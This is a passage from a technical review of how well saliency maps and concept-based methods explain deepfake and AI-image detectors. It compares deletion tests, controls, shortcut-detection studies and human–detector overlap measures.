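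Faint changes can also serve as the fill inside an explanation method. In *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025) modified LIME, SHAP, SOBOL and RISE, which replace parts of an image and measure how the detector's score changes. They filled each replaced part with the matching patch from a nearly identical copy of the image, altered so that the detector would call it real, instead of a grey or blurred patch. In the three-segment test, this improved LIME from 55.9% to 37.8% on FaceSwap and from 19.7% to 5.6% on NeuralTextures. SHAP improved on all four kinds of fake, but RISE got worse on Face2Face and FaceSwap. The scoring test makes the same sort of faint change as the new fill, which may favour the modified methods.

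### When the score is pinned near 1

Probability flattens near 1, which distorts deletion curves as well as gradients. Suppose a detector gives a fake a logit of 12, and removing the mouth halves it to 6. The probability falls from 0.99999 to 0.9975, a drop of about 0.0025. Another detector gives the same fake a logit of 1, and removing a patch of cheek lowers it to 0.5. The probability falls from 0.73 to 0.62, a drop of 0.11. The second drop in probability is about 44 times as large, although the first detector's logit fell twelve times as far.

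Biswas ran into this problem in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*. The better a detector was at recognising a generator's fakes, the closer its starting probability was to 1, with a correlation of 0.998. An initial deletion-curve analysis ranked the generators in the opposite order to every other measure, which made the maps look least faithful where the detector was most competent.

Biswas divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid, removed one patch at a time, and recorded how much the probability of "fake" changed. The faithfulness score is the rank correlation between these 64 changes and the patches' Grad-CAM values. A score of 1 means the map ranks the patches in the same order as their effects, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The sigmoid preserves the order of the logits, so a probability near 1 doesn't affect the ranking unless rounding makes the values equal.

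Grad-CAM maps were more faithful for generators whose fakes the detector identified better. Across 20 generators, the correlation between the faithfulness score and the detector's AUC was +0.94. The main detector, an Xception network trained on face swaps, had an AUC of about 0.95 on SimSwap and 0.94 on BlendFace, both face-swap generators. On these two, patches with higher Grad-CAM values had larger effects. On PixArt, which generates whole faces, and Wav2Lip, which alters the lower face to match speech, the AUC was 0.43 and 0.47, and the Grad-CAM values were unrelated to the effects. Grad-CAM maps from the same network can therefore be informative for some types of fake but not others.

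The correlation of 0.94 measures how closely faithfulness follows competence, not how faithful the best maps are. It could have been just as high if the scores had risen steadily from 0 to only 0.2. It also doesn't prove that low competence makes maps unfaithful, because the kinds of fake differ too. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.95 for the six face-swap generators and 0.43 to 0.77 for the eight whole-face generators. In a wholly generated face, the evidence may be everywhere, so that no single patch has much effect. This can't be the full explanation, since Wav2Lip changes only part of the face. In another part of the study, Biswas deliberately lowered competence by applying a detector trained on reenactments to the same images. Repeating the map test on that detector would separate the two explanations.

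Clipping may also contribute. When a detector classifies a fake as real, many cells of its Grad-CAM map for "fake" are likely to be negative, and Grad-CAM sets them to zero. The patches under those cells then have the same value, so the map can't be used to rank them, even if the unclipped map ranked them correctly.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a control map made without using the detector. Suppose the 16 patches in the middle of a face crop affect a detector's score most. A map that gives those patches one positive value and the other 48 zero would have a rank correlation of 0.75 with the true effects. For fakes on which the detector responds to no particular part of the image, the same map's correlation would average about 0. A central blob could therefore also become more "faithful" as the detector becomes more competent. Biswas's description of the test doesn't specify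 the fill or the number of images either.

### Seventeen maps against a random one

Kuturin and colleagues built their study of product photographs around such controls. Their detector is a small trained network on top of a frozen vision transformer. They computed each map for the raw logit, blurred regions starting with the highest-ranked, and calculated the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They then subtracted the AOPC of a random map on the same picture. A method passes if the 95% interval for the average difference lies above zero.

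They scored 17 maps this way, including the central blob and the edge drawing, on 200 photographs with local AI edits and 60 fully AI-generated images. The table gives the advantage of nine of these maps over the random map, with intervals in brackets. Occlusion blurs one patch at a time and records the drop in the logit.

| Map | 200 edited photographs | 60 generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | +0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
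| Occlusion | +0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | +0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 (0.093 to 0.176) | +0.069 (0.045 to 0.096) |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | +0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| LayerCAM | +0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | +0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) |
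| Central blob | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edge drawing | +0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |

Twelve maps passed on the edited photographs and eight on the generated ones. If no map were better than random, about one of the 34 comparisons would pass by chance. SmoothGrad passed on both sets, so its maps, though noisy, showed some of what this detector uses. None of the Grad-CAM variants passed on either set, and Grad-CAM was demonstrably worse than random on the generated photographs.

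The leading positions of RISE and occlusion call for some caution because, as Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge, the test favours methods of this type. Occlusion measures the effect of blurring a patch, and the test also blurs patches, so both rely on the same assumption about what removal means. This is less of a concern for SmoothGrad, which doesn't use blur.

Ranking the maps by localisation gave a very different order. In the pointing game, which counts how often a map's peak lands in the edited region, the edge drawing had a hit rate of 0.650, compared with 0.300 for SmoothGrad, 0.098 for Grad-CAM and 0.075 for the random map. RISE reached 0.800, but only five of its 200 maps had any positive values to score. A developer who chose a map by the pointing game would have picked the edge drawing, which does not depend on the detector and failed the deletion test.

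The maps passed almost none of the same tests on an earlier version of the detector, which still depended on a file-format cue. That version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and on those photographs no map beat the random one. Its logit was negative and nearly constant, so there was little for any map to explain. On 60 generated photographs, SmoothGrad and one other method barely passed, but Kuturin and colleagues note that chance alone would produce about two passes in 26 comparisons.

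Kuturin and colleagues also changed the fill on this earlier detector. With blur, a method that scores whole patches of similar pixels averaged 0.755 below the random map. With the average colour as the fill, it averaged 2.359 above. Two related methods also switched from negative to positive, but every one of these intervals includes zero, and a handful of images dominated the averages. The central blob, which contains no information about the detector, switched as well, from −0.761 to +1.412. These switches are better evidence that the test was unstable on a detector that hardly responded than that average colour is the right fill. They did not repeat the comparison on the better detector, so SmoothGrad's success there was shown only with blur.

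### Two different verdicts on Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM tracked the effects of patches well in Biswas's study whenever the detector was competent, but it did no better than a random map in the study by Kuturin and colleagues. The main reason is probably that the studies used different networks. Standard Xception ends with global average pooling and a single linear layer, so a last-layer Grad-CAM map shows how much each cell adds to the logit, before negative values are clipped. With Biswas's 256 × 256 images, the last layer has 8 × 8 cells, one for each patch in the test. Grad-CAM maps of a transformer aren't guaranteed to show these contributions, and different ways of adapting the method to transformers can produce very different maps. The poor result in the study by Kuturin and colleagues may therefore be specific to the adaptation and transformer they used.

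The two tests also measure different things. Biswas removed one patch at a time and compared the order of all 64, whereas AOPC adds up the drops in score as more of the image is removed. If a map put 60 minor patches in the right order but placed the four decisive ones last, its rank correlation would still be 0.65. In a deletion test, the classifier's score would hardly move until the end, and the map would do worse than a random order. A rank correlation also ignores the size and direction of the changes. It could be high even if every removal raised the "fake" score, as long as the patches with the highest map values raised it least.

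Both tests, like gradients, handle redundant evidence poorly, such as two flaws that are each enough for the full score. Removing one patch at a time has no visible effect because the other flaw remains. Cumulative deletion lowers the score only once both flaws are gone, so a heatmap gets no credit for finding the first.

The subject of the pictures is a weaker explanation. A face swap confines the forgery to the face, while a wholly generated photograph may have traces everywhere, which would make its regions harder to rank by importance. But SmoothGrad and seven other maps beat random on the generated photographs, so some regions did matter more than others. Grad-CAM also failed on the edited photographs, where the forgery was mostly local.

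According to the studies, a detector has to respond to the fakes before its maps can explain anything. They don't establish whether Grad-CAM on a competent convolutional face detector performs better than a central blob, because Biswas ran no controls and Kuturin and colleagues didn't test on faces. Running the controls on Biswas's images would answer this. For now, the case for Grad-CAM on Xception rests partly on the network's arithmetic and partly on a correlation that a central blob might also achieve.

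### What a deletion test has to report

To support the premise that a map is faithful to the model, a test needs to report at least the following:

1. **The output and layer that the map explains.** The test should measure changes in the logit, or in the difference between two logits.
2. **The fill.** A result should hold for at least two fills. The same fills on real faces show how much of the change comes from the hole itself.
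3. **The controls.** Random regions of the same size and shape, a central blob and an edge drawing should go through the same test on the same images.
4. **The advantage and its uncertainty.** The relevant number is the difference from the best control, with an interval based on independent videos or people.
5. **The generator and the detector's competence on it.** Each generator needs its own result.

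Suppose a developer tests 200 Face2Face videos on which the detector has an AUC of 0.97. Blurring the brightest tenth of the map lowers the logit by 1.8 on average, while blurring the brightest tenth of the best control lowers it by 1.1, a difference of 0.7 (interval 0.5 to 0.9). When the developer restores the original pixels instead of blurring, the difference is 0.5 (interval 0.3 to 0.7). On real faces, neither fill changes the logit by more than 0.1. These results would be good evidence that the map marks regions that affect this detector's score on Face2Face videos. If the interval had included zero, the map might still be faithful, but this test would not be evidence for that.

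## Whether maps reveal reliance on a wrong cue

A map can pass a deletion test and still leave a developer unaware that the classifier relies on a shortcut. The developer has to recognise the cue from the map and realise it is the wrong one. This has worked in some cases, including one in the original Grad-CAM paper.

### Shortcuts that maps helped expose

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from an image search engine. The classifier did well on other images from the search engine but classified only 82% of its test images correctly. Its Grad-CAM maps were bright over faces and hair, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The team then found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors to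 the training images without changing the size of either class and retrained the network, which then classified 90% of a more balanced test set correctly.

The map provided only part of the evidence for this diagnosis. A bright face could also have meant that the classifier relied on glasses or surgical caps. The mistakes and the counts of men and women suggested that the cue was gender, and retraining on different data tested that explanation. Accuracy on the search results could not have exposed the problem, because a rule based on gender alone would have been right on about 86% of them. With equal numbers of men and women in each job, the same rule would be right half the time.

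*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar case, in which LIME showed that a network recognised wolves in photographs by the snow in the background. Snow is easy to see and clearly not part of a wolf, so anyone looking at the map could tell what had gone wrong.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which object a map explained. They showed 43 crowd workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object. The workers named the correct object 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, while guessing would give about 50%.

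In another study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive values favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. People could pick the stronger network from its maps, but they did almost as well with guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change when the network's weights are random. Since the study compared only two networks, any consistent difference in how their maps look, such as sharpness, would have been enough to tell them apart. Neither network had a known shortcut, so the study didn't test whether maps help people find one.

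### Planted cues and users who don't know about them

According to Adebayo and colleagues, successful demonstrations often involve a cue that someone already knew or suspected. To test whether explanations help a user who has no such suspicion, they built networks with known faults. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or named dog breeds in photographs. The team added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

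To confirm that a network relied on one of these artefacts, they added the artefact to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of the images switched to the artefact's class. They counted a network as sound only if fewer than 10% switched, for every artefact and every class.

The study tested maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. It used structural similarity to compare each map with an ideal one that marks only the artefact. The table gives SmoothGrad's scores on images with the hospital tag.

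| Task | Network that relies on the tag | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The maps highlighted the tag for both faulty and sound networks. In two of the three tasks, the scores for the two groups were almost the same, so a developer who saw a bright tag could not conclude that the network relied on it. The tag's sharp edges may explain part of this. The tag may also slightly change a sound network's output score without changing the predicted class, in which case some of the brightness is accurate.

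None of the methods reliably indicated that the network relied on background blur, even in a test specifically for the blur. An accurate map would be bright over the background, but a viewer would probably look there for an object and find nothing suspicious.

A developer who doesn't know about an artefact may have only images without it. On such images, SmoothGrad maps from faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.33 to 0.41, which is weak to borderline on the team's own scale. To treat this difference as a warning, a developer would have to know how much maps from two sound networks differ.

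The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

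| Explanation | Sound network, user not warned | Faulty network, user not warned | Sound network, user warned | Faulty network, user warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad users rated the faulty network one point lower than people without an explanation did, so the maps had some use. But that rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and the typical user did not reject the network even after a warning about possible artefacts. Only the group that had both the warning and TCAV rejected it, and TCAV can test only concepts that the user thinks of.

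Adebayo and colleagues advise people who suspect that a classifier relies on a visible cue to draw maps for images that contain the cue, and for the class associated with it. Because maps can also highlight a cue the classifier doesn't rely on, a highlighted cue still needs another test.

### A signal that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) got a more favourable result by replacing the human viewer with an auxiliary classifier. They used simple pictures of shapes and three artefacts: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks to rely on it and 100 networks without it. They then trained the auxiliary classifier to recognise the faulty networks, using Integrated Gradients maps from 140 of the networks, and tested it on maps from the other 60.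 The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it found no usable information in the maps.

On flat shapes, the accuracy was 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. On three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 0.98 for all three, even for images from unaffected classes that did not contain the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would reveal to a person that the network was faulty.

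This does not contradict the user study, because the auxiliary classifier was given far more information. It was trained on 70 networks that relied on the artefact and 70 that did not, whereas a developer usually has one detector and no labelled examples of faulty ones. To use the approach on a fake-face detector, the developer would have to build many detectors with the same shortcut, which requires already knowing the shortcut. The auxiliary classifier also detects only whether a network is faulty. Its success on unaffected images suggests that training with the artefact changes the maps in general, which is a useful sign of a fault but doesn't identify the cue.

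The studies also use different scores. Cardozo and colleagues applied the structural similarity measure to artificial maps and got 0.965 for pure noise, against 1.000 for ideal maps. Their own score gave 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for ideal maps. Structural similarity can therefore give a useless map a nearly perfect score, which weakens the numerical results of Adebayo and colleagues but not their user study. The favourable results come from toy pictures, which vary much less than X-rays or faces.

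### One place, several possible cues

Even a faithful map gives only a location, which can hold several cues. Grad-CAM loses the identity of the cue when it adds up the weighted feature maps. Suppose one feature map responds to misshapen teeth and another to compression noise, and both have a weight of 1. The mouth cell gets the value 3 whether their activations there are 3 and 0 or 0 and 3. The heatmaps are identical, although misshapen teeth are a flaw in the forgery and compression noise comes from the history of the file. Pixel gradients are finer, but they also end up as one value per pixel.

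Catalogues of forgery traces suggest how many cues a classifier might rely on. *TriDF* (2025), a benchmark for explainable detection, separates signal distortions, such as blending and compression errors, from violations of anatomy or physics, and a single mouth can have both. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) lists several faults for the pupils alone, including irregular shapes, different sizes in the two eyes and ghosting.

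Grad-CAM maps show only location, so authors often add their own description of the cue. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) shows a Grad-CAM map highlighting the mouth and eyes of a fake, and describes these as the places where blending inconsistencies were most pronounced. The map would look the same if the detector had used the shape of the lips. The paper also reports that in 82% of correctly classified fakes, either Grad-CAM or a separate map of forensic traces overlapped meaningfully with the altered region. Two statistically independent maps that each overlapped in 58% of cases would give the same figure, and overlap also measures only location.

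To find out which property matters, a developer has to keep the mouth in place and change one property at a time.

| Possible cue in the mouth | A change that tests it |
|---|---|
| Misshapen teeth | Compare frames of the same fake with the mouth open and closed |
| Blending traces | Blend a real face with a slightly altered copy of itself |
| Compression noise | Save real and fake images again with the same encoder and settings |
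| Lip movement | Shuffle the frames, if the detector reads several at once |

If blending a real face with its own copy sharply raises the "fake" score, the detector responds to blending, whatever its map looks like. Because such edits can change more than the intended cue, several tests that agree are better evidence than one. For example, saving an image again may also blur the teeth, and opening the mouth also changes the expression.

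### A cue that is everywhere in the file

Some cues, such as file format, have no particular location in an image. Kuturin and colleagues found this cue in their collection of product photographs, from which they had removed every picture with a face. The hosting service had saved the 169,751 real photographs as WebP files, while the 16,776 generated images were saved as JPEGs. No product appeared in both the training and test images, so a detector could not succeed by recognising products.

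They scored detectors by PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision (the share of flagged images that are fake) against recall (the share of fakes that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.09 because 9.2% of the test images were fake. Their strongest detector scored 0.9999.

The team treated this as a warning. They saved the generated test images again as WebP, the format of the real photographs, and the same detector's score fell to 0.7254. With 95% of its flags correct, the detector could catch every fake before the change but only 34% afterwards. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 in the same test. This is only moderate evidence that saving the images again had not simply destroyed the signs of generation, because the public detectors were weak on these images to begin with.

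The team tried to fix the problem by training a new detector on generated images that they had converted to WebP. It scored 0.9976 on converted test images, but its median probability of "fake" for generated images in their original JPEG format was 0.0004. Only the generated training images had gone through the team's own encoder, so the detector had learned to recognise that encoder.

Putting both classes through the same final encoding worked. In a comparison with three training runs per setting, it raised PR-AUC on files in their original formats by 0.176 on average. The team had switched off the hand-designed features that measure compression most directly at the same time, but this made no difference on average. The final detector still depended somewhat on file history. When the team saved 3,000 test images in eight different ways, 33% crossed the detector's threshold under some encodings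 but not others.

Controlled changes to the files exposed this cue without the help of heatmaps. Kuturin and colleagues ran their map benchmark only on the two repaired detectors, so we don't know what a map of the original would have looked like. There is good reason to doubt that it would have helped, because compression leaves traces all over a picture and no highlighted area would look wrong. The traces are also often stronger around sharp edges, such as those of the eyes and lips. A faithful map of a detector that relies only on the file format could therefore be brightest on the features a developer hopes the detector uses.

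### Methods that try to name the feature

If adding up the feature maps hides the cue, a developer could look at them one by one. But the last layer of Xception has 2,048 of them, and a single one may respond to several unrelated things. Some recent methods therefore search for combinations of activations that a person can name.

Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, learned 16 such combinations, or concepts, from a late layer of an Xception detector trained on FaceForensics++. At each cell of the grid, the activations form a list of numbers $x$. Concept $i$ counts as present there if

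$$w_i^\top x > b_i$$

where $w_i$ is a learned list of weights and $b_i$ a threshold. The method also learns the direction in which the activations move when the concept becomes stronger, so a researcher can add or remove the concept inside the network.

To test the concepts, they took the activations for one face, replaced the strengths of its concepts with those from another face, and ran the rest of the network. In 87.34% of cases, the output matched the detector's prediction for the other face. They also corrected 99.8% of the detector's mistakes by adding and removing concepts.

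This is better evidence than a heatmap, because changing the concepts changes the detector's output. Still, the 87.34% should be compared with a baseline. If the pairs contained four fakes for every real face, as FaceForensics++ does, and the detector classified them correctly, the two faces in a pair would have the same label 68% of the time even if the swap had no effect. The 99.8% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a large enough change in a direction that favours "real" can make a network output "real", whether or not it relied on that direction for the original face.

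The concept names are a further weakness. The team based them on the region where a concept appears, the class it favours and the examples that activate it most strongly. The resulting names include "fake-mouth", "fake-eyes" and "real-nose", but "fake-mouth" doesn't describe what is wrong with the mouth. Some names are also doubtful. The "fake-neck" concept is present in 96.8% of real test images. Another concept appears in no image, yet Vanian and colleagues give it a sensitivity score of 0.98 for "real", close to the maximum of 1.

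The concepts distinguish some kinds of forgery. "Fake-nose" appears in 91.4% of the DeepFakes test images but only 10.9% of the Face2Face images. But the concepts barely separate NeuralTextures fakes from real faces. "Real-nose" appears in 83.5% of those fakes and 91.8% of real images. Either the detector misses many of these fakes or it detects them using evidence that the 16 concepts don't capture. Vanian and colleagues also point out that the concepts are specific to one network and one dataset, so another detector would probably need a new set.

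Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Deepfake Detective*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a list of feature strengths $h$ and then reconstructs them as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |h_j|$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum pushes most feature strengths towards zero, ideally leaving a few active features that each stand for one thing. This method was applied to a detector built on Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that processes images and text, with 250 real and 250 fake faces.

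To learn what the features respond to, the team added flaws to ten faces at eight increasing strengths. The flaws were warped geometry, inconsistent lighting, a blurred face boundary and mismatched colour. One feature became stronger with warping and another with blur. Real faces with added flaws also began to trigger responses that the team had seen in fakes, so the network was reacting to the flaws themselves. Names obtained this way are more informative about the cue than "fake-mouth" because they come from a controlled change to the image.

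They cover little of the detector so far. Only a few hundred of the 16,384 features had a correlation above 0.5 with the strength of a flaw, and most features have no name. Sahoo and Junkin also found that strengthening selected features raised the detector's accuracy and weakening them lowered it. But they studied only one model, and artificial blur may differ from the seam that real face-swapping software leaves. The approach can also identify only flaws that somebody thought to simulate, a limit it shares with the warned users in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. If the detector relied on the traces of a particular video encoder, testing for the four simulated flaws would not reveal it.

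### Overlap with the flaws that people mark

A researcher can check whether a detector's evidence coincides with flaws that people notice, without naming the features involved. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) compares the overall strength of a classifier's maps for each generator, ignoring location, with how often people misjudge that generator's images. The two were clearly related for classifiers that worked mainly on one generator, but the maps were less informative for classifiers that transferred well to others. This relation doesn't mean that people and classifiers use the same flaws, because a generator may leave both visible faults and invisible traces.

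In a bachelor's thesis, *Measuring Human–Model Alignment of Post-hoc Deepfake Evidence under Controlled Compression*, Semenova (2026) compared where people saw flaws in fake videos with where blurring most changed a detector's output. The human data came from ExDDV, a dataset in which people clicked on the flaws they saw. Semenova divided each frame into a 7 × 7 grid, blurred one cell at a time and recorded how much this changed the probability of "fake" given by GenD, a detector designed to work across datasets. The score is the share of clicks that land in the 20% of cells with the largest changes.

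On 1,245 frames from FaceForensics++, 81.3% of clicks landed in the top cells. People and detectors both concentrate on faces, so the roughly 20% expected from random cells is a poor baseline. Semenova therefore shuffled the clicks between frames, and 63.8% still landed in the top cells. Most of the overlap thus comes from where people click in general, and the other 17.5 percentage points come from the match between a click and its own frame.

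Part of that remainder may also arise because faces sit in different places in different videos, so a click from another frame may miss the face. Shuffling clicks relative to the eyes and mouth would be a stricter test. The 1,245 frames come from only 243 videos, so they are not independent.

The detector's labels make the overlap harder to interpret. GenD labelled only 35.9% of these frames fake, although all came from fake videos. The sensitivity score is the same whether blurring a cell raises or lowers the probability of "fake", so a clicked mouth could rank highly because it made the detector more likely to label the face real. When Semenova compressed the videos heavily, 14.4% of the labels changed but the overlap stayed at 82.2%, so a high overlap doesn't show that the labels are correct.

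It also does not establish that the person and the detector responded to the same flaw within a cell. ExDDV's written descriptions of the flaws could help researchers choose what to change in the image.
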